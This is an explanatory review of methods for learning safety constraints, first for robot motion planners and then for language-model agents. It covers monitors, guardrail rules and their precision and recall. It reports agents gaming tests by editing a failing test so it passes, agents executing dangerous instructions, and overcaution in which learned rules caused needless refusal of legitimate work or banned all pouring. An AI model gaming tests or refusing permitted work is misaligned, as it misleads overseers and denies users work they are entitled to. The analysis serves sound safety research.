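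In *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) learn such constraints from video. A typical one is a minimum distance between a point on the robot and the centre of an obstacle. Their planner enforces it as a hard constraint, and in 1,000 simulated drives and 1,000 simulated arm movements it always avoided the true obstacle. A method that learned only a cost function, with no hard constraint, avoided it in 7% of the drives and 2% of the arm movements. That method's model of the dynamics was also less accurate, so the missing constraint may not explain the whole difference. When two simulated arms pulled a rope past an obstacle, the hard constraint kept the rope clear in only 92 of 100 trials, probably because the rope didn't move exactly as the model predicted.

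An optimiser tends to push a plan up to the boundary, because a wider detour scores worse on its objective. If the learned clearance is 3 cm too small, the plan may pass 3 cm too close. If the constraint is too strict, the problem has no solution. The solver that Qiu and colleagues use searches only near its starting guess, so when it fails, a permitted plan may still exist elsewhere.

A penalty replaces the prohibition with a price:

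minimise cost(plan) + λ × violation(plan).

An engineer can raise λ until the violations stop, but a value that rules out one shortcut may be too low to rule out a more rewarding one, as in the earlier two-route example.

A planner that uses a penalty always returns a plan, which helps when a false alarm would otherwise block the only route. But it also returns a plan when it should have refused. The survey *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that if a planner samples candidate plans and every sample violates the constraint, the plan it chooses does too. *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses penalties during training, when an inaccurate model might leave no permitted plan, and hard constraints once the robot is in use.

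Penalties are especially awkward when two rules conflict. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) tests such a conflict with a robot that can reach its goal only by leaving its lane or crossing a forbidden region. The planner uses the cross-entropy method, which samples many plans, keeps the best, samples new plans similar to those, and repeats. To choose the best, it applies the rules in order of priority and discards the plans that fail each one. If a rule would eliminate every remaining plan, the planner keeps those that violate it least.

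The table compares this planner with three alternatives. Each cell gives the number of runs out of 20, first when the forbidden region is the more important rule and then when the lane is.

| Planner | Reached the goal | Broke the more important rule | Broke the less important rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal penalties | 20 / 20 | 20 / 11 | 12 / 20 |
| Penalties tuned to the order | 20 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 20 |
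| All rules before progress | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Strict priorities | 20 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 20 |

Tuned penalties did as well as strict priorities, but someone had to choose new weights whenever the order of priorities changed. The strict planner reached the goal because progress towards it ranked above both rules. When Roldan Sanchez and colleagues ranked progress last, the robot obeyed both rules by standing still. A prohibition that must never be broken has to rank above progress, so the robot may sometimes stall.

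### When the constraint is uncertain

Demonstrations usually leave many constraints possible, and a planner that insists on satisfying all of them may find no plan. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, instead limit the probability of a violation:

minimise cost(plan) subject to Pr(plan is safe) ≥ 1 − ε.

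Their program finds every constraint of a given form, such as a box, that is consistent with the demonstrations. In their tests it treats all of these as equally likely, so the probability that a plan is safe is the share of them that the plan satisfies. Suppose an obstacle extends from a wall to an edge that could be anywhere from 2 to 4 m away. A robot that passes 3.8 m from the wall is safe with probability 90%. With ε = 10%, it may not pass any closer. If something else blocks the space beyond 3.5 m, no plan meets the limit. The program can then look for the smallest ε that some plan meets, which here is 25%, and a person can decide whether that is acceptable.

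One test involved a simulated drone that carried a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of unknown size. The drone couldn't satisfy every possible constraint in the time allowed, so the planner sent it over the obstacle at some risk of exceeding its control limit, with alternative plans ready in case it did. This planner averaged 0.54 violations. A planner that added randomly sampled constraints until no plan could satisfy them averaged 1.30, and an optimistic one that avoided only what was certainly forbidden averaged 9.10. In a maze where it was possible to satisfy every possible constraint, doing so gave an objective value of 6.29, compared with 1.28 for the new method (lower is better).

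In these comparisons, the true constraint was always one of those the planner considered possible, but in a test with a robot arm it wasn't. The arm struck a box that the demonstrations hadn't revealed, and no single-box constraint could explain both the demonstrations and the collision. The planner switched to a two-box constraint, planned again and reached the goal with 8.19 radians of joint movement. A planner that deleted only the branches known to be unsafe needed 143.31 radians, because it didn't infer from one collision that neighbouring branches were probably blocked too.

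A planner can limit the total risk more easily than the probabilistic shields that Heck and colleagues studied, which have information only about the path the agent has taken. A planner that chooses the actions for every path before the run starts can add up the risk across those paths. In the coin-toss example with a limit of 50%, it could plan the fatal action in one room and the harmless action in the other.

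### Planning with a learned automaton

For a rule about order, such as "dry off before recharging", a planner can run an automaton alongside its world model, as in the planner that Tumova and colleagues describe. In *Probabilistic Specification Learning for Planning with Safety Constraints* (2021), Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues did this with an automaton learned from demonstrations, in a world where only the robot acts. The 2026 system with the underwater robot extends that work to worlds with other agents and several costs.

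In both versions, a demonstration is a sequence of labels such as "water" or "carpet". The program arranges these sequences in a tree and merges compatible nodes, much as Tappler and colleagues' program did to learn its grid worlds. Merging lets the resulting automaton accept sequences that nobody demonstrated, some of which may be unsafe.

One test used a grid in which a robot must reach a charging station, avoid lava, and dry off on a carpet before charging if it has been in water. With cautious merging, the program learned the drying rule from five demonstrations. It also learned that the robot must charge immediately after leaving the carpet, because every demonstration that included the carpet ended that way. More aggressive merging removed the drying rule and left an automaton that required only that the robot reach a charger. How aggressively to merge is an open problem.

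The remedy is to write the safety rules by hand and use them to restrict the merging. The program translates the rules into a second automaton and marks each node of the tree with the state this automaton would be in at that point. It merges two nodes only if their marks match, so it never merges a node where the robot is wet with one where it is dry. If the demonstrations obey the written rules, every sequence the finished automaton accepts also obeys them.

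Another option is to learn without restrictions and delete the unsafe transitions afterwards. This is equally safe, but the remaining probabilities must be rescaled to sum to one, which distorts what the program learned about the demonstrator's preferences. In the five-demonstration test, the errors in the probabilities were about 22 times as large as with restricted merging, and the automaton had 13 states instead of 5. Restricted merging was slower in the 2026 comparison, but learning is fast either way. The basic algorithm took less than 0.01 seconds on the five demonstrations, compared with 95 seconds for an earlier method that searched for a formula.

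The 2021 planner looks for the plan that the demonstrator would most prefer, treating frequently demonstrated behaviour as preferred. It gives a transition with probability p a weight of −log p. Adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the lowest total weight is the most probable sequence. An ordinary shortest-path algorithm can find this path. In a version of the underwater task, for example, the sequence "nothing, shipwreck, nothing, fish" has probability 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0192 and a total weight of 3.95. Sequences that the automaton rejects have no path to the end, so the planner can't choose them.

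Watanabe and colleagues used this planner to have a robot arm build an arch from two cylinders and a block. Five of the nine demonstrations were as fast as possible, and one took three times as many actions. The model of the arm had about 20,000 states and the learned automaton had four. Planning took 0.036 seconds, and the arm built the arch in the preferred way. In the underwater task, the program recovered the true automaton from 1,000 sequences, with every probability correct to within 0.02. When the researchers moved the fish into the robot's path, the same automaton produced a plan that visited the fish before the shipwreck, although the demonstrations favoured the opposite order.

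### Several costs and other agents

The 2026 version treats the other agents as an opponent, like the environment in the hot-water-tank game, and tracks costs such as energy alongside the preference cost. Since these costs usually conflict, the program computes the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs for which no alternative is better on every cost. It works backwards from the end of the task. The program keeps the best guarantees that any option offers when the robot chooses, but when another agent chooses, it keeps only what the robot can guarantee whatever that agent does.

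Suppose another agent can lead the robot into situation A or situation B. In A, the robot can guarantee costs of at most (5, 5). In B, it can guarantee either (1, 10) or (10, 1). Before the other agent chooses, the robot can guarantee (5, 10) or (10, 5). The user picks one of these two pairs of limits, and the program then finds a strategy that keeps the costs within them.

Watanabe and colleagues tested this on a robot that pours three liquors into a shaker while a person next to it may borrow the bottles. A written rule prohibited pouring the third liquor before the other two, and the program learned the rest from three demonstrations. One strategy guaranteed a distance cost of at most 4.41 and a preference cost of at most 12.65, while another guaranteed at most 4.68 and 10.88. In one run, the robot moved a bottle early to shorten its own route in case the person took a different bottle.

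In an underwater task with a moving fish, one strategy guaranteed an energy cost of at most 40 and a preference cost of at most 40.7. Another guaranteed at most 59 for energy and 20.0 for preference. The robot completed the task within the guaranteed costs in all 1,000 simulations, in which the other agents' behaviour was chosen at random.

The table gives the computing times on a dual-core laptop. The transitions are those in the combined game of world model and automaton.

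| Task | Transitions | Time to find the trade-offs | Time to find the strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging station with a pedestrian | 100,007 | 210 s | 88 s |
| Cocktails | 67,298 | 499 s | 67 s |
| Moving fish and shipwreck | 585,721 | 1,087 s | 91 s |
| Catching one of two agents | 1,376,348 | 1,627 s | 279 s |

These times are acceptable if the program runs before the task starts, but too long if the robot has to replan while a person waits. The number of trade-offs is also unclear, because for the moving fish it is six in the paper's text and one in its table of results.

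If the learned part of the automaton is wrong, the written rules still hold, but aggressive merging can erase a prohibition that nobody wrote down, as it erased the drying rule. A false learned rule such as "charge immediately after the carpet" only removes harmless plans. If no strategy can complete the task against every move the other agents might make, the guaranteed cost at the start stays infinite, so the engineer can see that none exists.

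### Why search finds the mistakes

A planner tests a learned constraint harder than a passive monitor does, because it searches for the plan that takes the least time or effort among those the constraint allows. Prohibitions often rule out shortcuts, so the unsafe plans that a constraint wrongly allows are often quicker or easier than the safe ones. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in mathematical optimisation, where optimisers move towards extreme points and so systematically exploit small errors in a learned constraint.

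Suppose a planner has 1,000 candidate plans, of which 100 are unsafe and cheaper than every safe one. The constraint misses 2% of unsafe plans, independently of one another. The planner chooses an unsafe plan if even one of the 100 passes, which happens with probability

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If the system instead picked one of the 1,000 plans at random and a monitor checked it with the same constraint, the probability that the plan was unsafe and passed would be 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2%. To reduce the planner's probability of choosing an unsafe plan to 1%, the constraint could miss only about one unsafe plan in 10,000. A more thorough search increases the risk, and with ten times as many plans of each kind, the planner is practically certain to choose an unsafe one.

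The errors aren't independent in practice, because a learned constraint that misclassifies one plan will probably misclassify similar ones. In the extreme case, the constraint would miss either all 100 plans or none, and the probability of missing any would be only 2%. Real cases should fall somewhere between this extreme and independence. But 98% accuracy on recorded runs is a poor guide to how often a planner will choose an unsafe plan.

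False alarms usually do less damage here. If the constraint wrongly rejects the best safe plan, the planner can use the next best one, if there is one.

### Margins and several models

A safety margin moves the boundary away from the forbidden region. Qiu and colleagues add up the possible prediction errors over a plan and increase the required distance accordingly. When they also shifted the camera's measurements of the rope and the obstacle by up to 5 mm, they raised the required clearance from 38.0 to 39.3 cm to allow for errors in the learned constraint. Part of that increase depended on values they assumed for illustration.

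Ovalle and colleagues set the margin from data. One model predicts the quantity that the rule limits, and a second predicts the size of the first one's error. The margin on each side of the first prediction is the predicted error multiplied by a factor q, chosen so that the resulting interval contains the true value for a target share of held-out examples, such as 95%. A plan passes only if the rule permits every value in the interval. Suppose the minimum gap is 2 m, the predicted gap is 2.5 m and q is 2. A predicted error of 0.2 m gives an interval from 2.1 to 2.9 m, so the plan passes, but with a predicted error of 0.4 m the interval starts at 1.7 m and the plan fails.

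In tests on real-world applications, the share of this method's solutions that satisfied the true constraint consistently reached the target. However, the guarantee assumes that the constraint doesn't systematically select plans whose intervals are wrong. An unsafe plan passes only when its interval is wrong, so the assumption may fail when a planner searches through many unsafe plans that score well on its objective.

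Another remedy is to use several models for the same constraint. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) recommends this for constraints in particular, because an error in a learned objective leads to a worse solution, while an error in a learned constraint can lead to a forbidden one. If two models each miss 2% of unsafe plans independently and every plan must pass both, the 87% probability falls to about 4%. But models trained on the same data tend to miss the same unsafe plans. If both miss the same 1%, the probability is still at least 63%.

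Ovalle and colleagues describe a version that trains each model on a different random resample of the data and requires a chosen share of the models, such as 90%, to accept the plan. Using more models generally made the solutions more reliable in earlier experiments. But the method has no formal guarantee, and each added model makes the planning problem larger, until it is too large to solve.

### Limits on the search

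An engineer can also use a trust region, which keeps the planner away from plans unlike those in the training data, where the learned constraint is least reliable. *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of defining a trust region and found that the isolation forest performed best in both solution quality and computing time. An isolation forest splits the data at random and treats a point as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. If a trust region excluded 90 of the 100 low-cost unsafe plans, the probability of an unsafe choice would fall from 87% to 18%.

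Keeping the plan inside the region prevents the planner from finding good plans that differ from past behaviour. The region may also contain no plan that the learned constraint permits. In that case, *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) keeps the plan inside the region but lets it violate the constraint at a penalty. This avoids relying on predictions far from the data, but the resulting plan violates the constraint, so for a safety rule it would be better to stop.

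### Checks after planning

A system can also check the finished plan. In *Learning Constraints via Demonstration for Safe Planning* (2007), an early example, Kuter, Levine and colleagues used constraints learned from a demonstration to coordinate several planners. The task was to adjust blocks of airspace reserved for different aircraft so that the blocks didn't conflict. As an expert did this, a program called ConstraintLearner recorded the lowest and highest value of each quantity, such as an aircraft's minimum altitude, and widened the range if a later step contained a value outside it.

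With few examples, these ranges are too narrow. In one illustration, the true limits were 25,000 and 40,000 feet, but the first five altitudes the expert chose ran from 25,278 to 37,321. A plan to fly at 39,000 feet would therefore have caused a false alarm. To address this, Kuter and colleagues proposed a Bayesian version that starts with typical limits for such airspaces. A setting ε controls how far the learned limits may extend beyond the demonstrated values. With ε = 0, the program uses the demonstrated range.

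Several planners used the constraints to propose parts of a plan. Parts that were acceptable on their own could conflict when combined, so another program, SafetyChecker, applied all the parts to a simulated airspace and tested every constraint again. It reported each violation with a severity between 0 and 1, and the planners repaired the worst ones first. If they found no completely safe plan in time, the system could accept mild violations. Kuter and colleagues illustrated the design with examples but did not measure how many conflicts it prevented.

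SafetyChecker could catch conflicts between the parts of a plan, but it used the same learned constraints as the planners and so would repeat their mistakes. Catching those mistakes requires a different source of information, such as a detailed simulator or a person. The probability that an unsafe plan gets through also depends on how the planner responds to a rejection. Suppose an independent check misses 2% of unsafe plans, and the planner submits the 100 unsafe plans in turn until one is accepted. The check is then part of the search, and the probability that an unsafe plan gets through is again 87%. If the system stops at the first rejection and calls a person, the probability is 2%.

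## How are safety rules for language-model agents learned from their records?

The software that runs a language-model agent logs each tool call. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses such logs to improve safety rules that experts have written. Each event in a log has a timestamp, a type (before an action, after an action, or a change of state), a snapshot of the state, the action and the tool's output. The logs don't record whether a run was safe, so someone has to add labels.

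Some labels are a by-product of rules already in use. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules with a trigger, a check and a response. One rule is triggered when the agent is about to transfer money. It checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, makes the agent ask the user to permit or stop the transfer. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prescribed action or make the language model reconsider its plan. Ma and colleagues point out that when users approve or reject tool calls, their answers accumulate into labelled data.

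Users' approvals and refusals reveal more about a rule's false alarms than about the dangerous calls it misses. If a user approves a call that a rule flagged, the rule may have raised a false alarm, and if the user refuses, the rule was probably right. But when no rule flags a dangerous call and the agent doesn't ask for confirmation on its own, the user has no chance to refuse it. A program that learned only from these answers would therefore get many reasons to loosen the rules and few to tighten them. Someone has to review the logs or report the damage afterwards to find the missed calls. People may also approve flagged calls out of habit, which wrongly labels the dangerous ones as safe.

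### Where expert rules fail

AgentSpec's hand-written rules did very well in their first tests. A simulated household robot received dangerous instructions in ten categories, such as pouring water on a laptop. Without rules it carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a category, and with rules it carried out none. It still completed 54% of safe tasks with the rules, down from 59% without them. When a coding agent received risky instructions, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless. However, Wang and colleagues had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, and the coding test contained no ordinary tasks.

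Ma and colleagues tested expert-written AgentSpec rules on a mixture of safe and unsafe runs and got much worse results. They measured precision, the share of flagged runs that were unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe runs that the rules flagged. For a coding agent, precision was 0.54 and recall 0.97, so the rules caught almost every unsafe run, but nearly half of the runs they flagged were safe. For a household robot, precision was 1.00 and recall 0.33, so the rules raised no false alarms but missed two-thirds of the unsafe runs.

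Differences in labeling probably explain part of the contrast. Ma and colleagues also counted a household run as unsafe if the robot approached a danger zone without precautions or carried liquid near electronics, and these criteria may cover hazards that the original rules didn't target. Even accurate rules can become outdated when developers change the agent's model, tools or prompts.

### Editing rules with counterexamples

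AutoSpec starts from the expert's rules and edits them until they fit the labelled runs better. It also needs a library of predicates, 16 to 24 per domain in the tests, such as "runs a destructive command" or "the robot is near a danger zone". A rule fires on an event if its condition is true of that event, and a run counts as unsafe if any rule fires on any of its events. The program repeats four steps:

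1. Apply the current rules to all the labelled runs and collect the misses and false alarms.
2. Look for predicates that distinguish the misses from the false alarms.
3. Use those predicates to build candidate edits, singly or in combination.
4. Score each candidate on all the labelled runs, and adopt the best one if it improves on the current rules.

It stops when the score reaches a target, when no candidate is an improvement, or after a set number of rounds.

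The second step uses inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples. Given background facts, positive examples and negative examples, the solver searches for a hypothesis that, together with the facts, implies every positive example and none of the negative ones. In AutoSpec, the facts state which predicates hold at which event of which run. The positive examples are the unsafe runs that the rules missed, and the negative examples are the safe runs that they flagged. A hypothesis is a list of alternatives joined by "or", each made of predicates joined by "and". The solver prefers the hypothesis with the fewest predicates.

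AutoSpec doesn't adopt the hypothesis as a rule. It takes the predicates from it and applies them through four kinds of edit:

| Edit | Change | Corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Add a condition | "A" becomes "A and B" | false alarms |
| Add an exception | "A" becomes "A and not B" | false alarms |
| Add a branch | "A" becomes "A or C" | misses |
| Remove a condition | "A and B" becomes "A" | misses |

The score is mainly the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

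F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + misses).

Ties go to the candidate with higher precision, then to the one with fewer unresolved counterexamples, and then to the one with fewer rules.

This formula gives misses and false alarms equal weight, so an edit can remove protection and still pass the check. In the coding test, the expert rules caught 37 unsafe runs, missed one and raised 31 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.70. Suppose an exception removed 20 of the false alarms but let five more unsafe runs through. F1 would rise to 0.79, and the program could adopt the exception. An engineer could protect the most important prohibitions by preventing the program from editing them, as Watanabe and colleagues do with their written rules.

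### The network-call example

To illustrate the method, Ma and colleagues describe a dataset of 10 unsafe and 15 safe runs with a single starting rule, which flags any network call. The rule flags nine safe scripts that only use a package manager, a tool for installing software. In the first round, the program finds that the predicate "package manager" identifies these scripts and adds it as an exception. One unsafe script is still missing. It steals credentials and reaches the network through a separate process, so the predicate "network call" is false for it. In the second round, the program adds a branch to catch it, which gives the rule

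(network call and not package manager) or (reads credentials and external host).

After the first round, the rule catches nine of the ten unsafe runs with a precision of 0.75, so it must also flag three safe runs. If the new branch catches the tenth unsafe run without flagging any more safe ones, precision rises to 10/13, or 0.77, and F1 from 0.82 to 0.87.

The second branch comes from a comparison of the missed script with two of the false alarms:

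| Run | Network call | Reads credentials | External host | Package manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed theft of credentials | no | yes | yes | no |
| First false alarm | yes | no | no | yes |
| Second false alarm | yes | no | no | yes |

According to Ma and colleagues, the solver learns "reads credentials and external host". But this isn't the smallest hypothesis that fits. "Reads credentials" is true of the missed script and false of both safe ones, and the same goes for "external host", so either predicate would be enough by itself. A rule against reading credentials would block every ordinary login. The check in the fourth step would expose this problem only if the labelled runs included safe ones that read credentials. (The two safe scripts are also out of place in the second round, because the exception from the first round should already have cleared them.)

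The example has a more serious problem with timing. Ma and colleagues say that the script reads the credentials at one step and contacts the external host at another. But each of their rules fires on a single event, and predicates joined by "and" must all hold on that event. Under those definitions, the new branch would never fire on the script it was meant to catch.

This matters because Ma and colleagues motivate their method with such combinations. Reading credentials is harmless and calling an outside service is routine, but calling one after reading credentials may be theft. One solution, which their framework allows, is a predicate that records earlier actions, such as "this run has already read credentials". Another is a temporal rule, such as "never contact an external host after reading credentials", with an automaton to track the order of actions. They leave temporal operators to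 future work.

### Results on 291 runs

The data consisted of 191 coding runs and 100 household runs. The 91 unsafe coding runs came from RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of risky programs, and a language model generated the 100 safe ones. Fifty-two of the household runs were unsafe. The labels were assigned by hand for the study, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with real approvals and refusals.

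Each cell in the table gives precision, recall and F1. The classifier is a language model that received five labelled examples of each kind.

| Method | Coding agent | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 0.54 / 0.97 / 0.70 | 1.00 / 0.33 / 0.49 |
| Language-model classifier | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.81 | 0.84 / 0.92 / 0.88 |
| AutoSpec without logic programming | 1.00 / 0.32 / 0.48 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.67 |
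| Random edits | 0.54 / 0.97 / 0.69 | 1.00 / 0.33 / 0.49 |
| AutoSpec | 0.96 / 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.93 / 0.94 / 0.93 |

AutoSpec needed four rounds for the coding agent and five for the robot, with at most about 20 seconds of computing in each case. Choosing predicates by logic programming and combining edits both made a large difference. When AutoSpec could make only one edit at a time, its F1 on the coding runs fell from 0.98 to 0.72. Fixing a miss often creates new false alarms, so AutoSpec may have to add a branch and an exception together.

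Ten practitioners also compared AutoSpec's rules with the classifier's explanations. On a five-point scale, they rated the rules 4.97 for ease of understanding and 4.83 for ease of modification, versus 3.45 and 2.73 for the classifier. This is good evidence that people like readable rules, but it doesn't show that they would notice an incorrect rule, because Ma and colleagues had shown them the correct label for each run.

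### How reliable are these scores?

Ma and colleagues say that they edited the rules on one part of the data and calculated the scores in the table on another, but the household numbers don't fit that description. The expert rules missed 35 unsafe household runs with a recall of 0.327, which implies 52 unsafe runs, the total in the whole household dataset. AutoSpec's F1 scores, 0.980 and 0.933, are also identical to those they report for the data on which it edited the rules.

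The coding numbers have a similar inconsistency. The other methods' results imply that the test had 38 unsafe runs. If AutoSpec caught all 38 and raised two false alarms, its precision would be 0.95, but the reported value is 0.96, which would fit 48 unsafe runs. AutoSpec's best-known scores may therefore measure how well its rules fit the data they were learned from.

Ma and colleagues got a better estimate from a separate experiment, in which the program learned rules from 70% of the runs in each domain and the rules were tested on the other 30%. F1 was 0.96 for the coding agent and 0.84 for the household robot. The robot's rules had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.89. With 30 test runs, these figures would fit 16 unsafe runs caught, 2 missed, and 4 false alarms among 12 safe runs. The robot's F1 is still far better than the expert rules' 0.49 on the full dataset, but a robot that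 refused a third of its safe tasks would be hard to use.

The safe coding runs were also unusually easy to classify, because Ma and colleagues prompted a model for harmless programs that resembled the unsafe ones but would not trigger the security predicates that the rules are built from. The prompts evidently didn't work every time, since the expert rules still raised 31 false alarms. Real backup scripts read system files and real clean-up scripts delete files, so the learned rules would probably raise more false alarms in everyday use.

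About half of the runs in both domains were unsafe, far more than a working agent should produce. In the main household test, AutoSpec's rules caught 94% of the unsafe runs and flagged 4 of the 48 safe ones (8%). If only 1% of runs were unsafe, the same error rates would produce about nine false alarms for every correct one. Users may then start approving everything, and AutoSpec would learn from those approvals.

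### Rules from failed coding runs

*AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) learns rules from failures alone, whereas AutoSpec uses both safe and unsafe runs. Dai and Wang collected 642 recorded failures of coding agents. Each came from a multi-step task in which one step was a trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. They built rules from 461 of these records, which came from 282 tasks, and kept 100 other tasks for testing.

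For each record, the program extracts the context, the faulty action, its outcome and the evidence for it, and turns them into a rule with five fields. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug but changes the failing test so that it passes. The rule would be:

- **When:** the task requires a fix to the source code and a test exposes the bug
- **Do not:** change the test to get around the failure
- **Unless:** the task explicitly asks for a correction to the test
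- **Instead:** fix the code and run the test again
- **Apply at:** changes to the project and validation

The program then merged rules that restricted the same decision in the same circumstances, which reduced 461 findings to 15 rules. Before the agent uses a tool, it loads the rules for that type of work into its prompt. The agent can ignore these rules because they don't block anything, whereas the guards in MetaAct remove an action from the agent's options.

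Dai and Wang tested Claude Code, a coding agent, with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran each of the 100 tasks three times with the rules and three times without.

| Result | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Some abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Trap handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All feasible legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work refused or abandoned without need | 0% | 19.3% |
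| Fully successful | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The rules improved safety considerably and added only 2.5% to the cost of each run. The drop in completed legitimate work could be due to chance, but the unnecessary refusals were too frequent to be explained that way. In a typical failure, the agent recognised the trap but also abandoned the rest of the task.

Three reviewers judged every run and could tell which runs had used the rules, because the rules appeared in the traces. This could have biased them, even though they agreed closely with one another. The experiment also didn't compare the rules with a general instruction to be careful, or with 15 rules that a person had written, so some of the improvement may have come from added caution rather than from anything specific to the recorded failures. Every task contained a trap, so the tests don't show how often the rules would interfere with ordinary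 work.

### Drafting a rule after an accident

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) has the agent write a new guardrail rule after each incident it detects. A developer first describes in ordinary English the incidents to look for, such as "a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected directory", and gives instructions for repairing the damage. After each relevant tool call, the agent checks whether an incident has occurred. If so, it carries out the repair, ends the task and drafts the rule from its plan, the tool call and the state of the environment. In later tasks, the system checks each plan against the rule before the agent acts.

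For the copied file, the guardrail blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into users' folders. The method has turned an event rule into an action rule, with the usual drawbacks. The guardrail also blocks the copying of harmless system files, and it doesn't stop an agent from printing the sensitive file's contents into a new document.

When people wrote the incident descriptions, the household robot detected all 143 test incidents, and its guardrails prevented 138 from recurring. When a language model wrote the descriptions too, the guardrails prevented about 90% of the detected incidents in coding, household and browser tasks. These figures mostly show that a guardrail works against the incident that produced it. Xiao and colleagues also ran 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks, and the agent mistook none of them for incidents. But the browser agent completed only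 8 of its 35 tasks, and the test didn't measure how often the drafted guardrails would block a harmless plan.

Language models tend to write rules that are too narrow or too broad. Some of the incident descriptions in AIR covered only a metal fork in a microwave, not other dangerous objects, while others were little more than a warning that a microwave may cause a fire. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for AgentSpec. One rule protected only the configuration files named in the examples. Another, meant to prevent spills, banned all pouring, including watering plants. The corresponding hand-written rule checked a list of things that may safely get wet.

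### Recording what is still allowed

A learner is less likely to produce a rule like the ban on pouring if it has to state what remains permitted. *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) builds this requirement into its rules by giving each one a field for harmless exceptions. Each entry in a separate "safety memory" also pairs blocked cases with similar allowed ones. The program can edit four parts: the rules, the safety memory, the system prompt, which contains the agent's general instructions, and a policy for using tools.

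In each round, the agent attempts a fixed set of tasks. A second language model diagnoses the unsafe runs, decides which part was responsible and proposes a limited edit. The program adopts the edit only if the agent becomes safer and its usefulness doesn't fall. A rejected edit goes back to the second model with the reason for the rejection, so the model can avoid repeating the mistake. The program accepted only a handful of edits over 20 rounds, the last in round 17.

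One rule from round 17 came from the request "Download the best note-taking app on my phone." The agent had searched for apps and tried to install one. The new rule allows it to recommend apps and explain how to use the official store, but not to install anything. This is more precise than refusing to discuss apps, but it still prevents the agent from doing what the user asked. Whether that counts as safer depends on how the benchmark defines safety.

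Qu and colleagues developed the edits on 15 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark of risky situations for agents, and tested them on 185 others. The last four rows of the table show the results of replacing one part of the final version with its original.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Unsafe runs without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.6% | 42.9% | 38.7% |
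| Before editing | 8.6% | 25.7% | 33.5% |
| After editing | 5.5% | 19.8% | 47.6% |
| Original rules restored | 6.4% | 19.8% | 47.2% |
| Original memory restored | 7.7% | 26.4% | 40.7% |
| Original system prompt restored | 7.0% | 19.8% | 44.9% |
| Original tool policy restored | 7.3% | 23.0% | 47.0% |

Most of the protection against attacks existed before any learning, and the edits mainly restored usefulness. Of the four parts, the memory contributed the most and the learned rules the least. This suggests that the memory's pairs of blocked and allowed cases helped, although the experiment didn't test the pairing separately.

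The same model, GPT-5.5, proposed the edits and judged the results, so the edits may partly be tailored to that judge. When Qu and colleagues used two other models to propose edits, attacks still succeeded just 4.3% and 5.9% of the time, but the agent completed only 40.4% and 36.0% of tasks under attack. The gain in safety therefore seems more robust than the gain in usefulness. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge, the edits cut the average harm score from 19.8% to 9.8%.

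### Learning the agent's habits instead of the rule

ProbGuard, the monitor by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, uses an agent's records only to estimate how likely a run is to stay safe. Experts define the unsafe states, so the traces don't need to be labeled safe or unsafe, and the program just counts transitions between states. In the stove example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off at 184 points in the traces. The stove was on at the next step in 31 of those cases, so the estimated probability of that transition is 17%.

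Unlike AutoSpec's rules, these predictions provide a warning before any single event looks dangerous. In one simulated driving scenario, the monitor predicted a collision 12.6 seconds in advance when it was set to intervene once the estimated chance of remaining safe fell to 30%. Raising this threshold to 70% increased the warning time to 38.7 seconds, but it also increased false alarms. The monitor flagged none of the safe driving scenarios at 30%, three-quarters of them at 50%, and all of them at 70%. In the household tasks, the agent completed only 10% of tasks under the strictest setting that halted it, compared with 59% without a monitor.

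More records improve ProbGuard's probability estimates but can't correct its definition of unsafe states. If the expert forgot to list an unattended iron, the monitor would treat it as harmless even if fires often followed. AutoSpec could add a branch for the iron if someone labelled those runs unsafe and its library had a suitable predicate. The two methods could be combined, using labelled records to correct the definition of unsafe states and the Markov chain to predict when the agent is likely to reach one. The 30 traces per task in these tests are too few for formal error bounds on the predictions.

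### Rules from imagined accidents

An agent's own records contain only accidents that have already happened. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, a Google DeepMind study by Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), generates dangerous scenes instead. The method starts with an ordinary photograph from a robot's or a person's camera. An image-and-text model suggests a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator adds it. The first model then invents situations, lists good and bad instructions for each, and writes rules against the bad ones, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."

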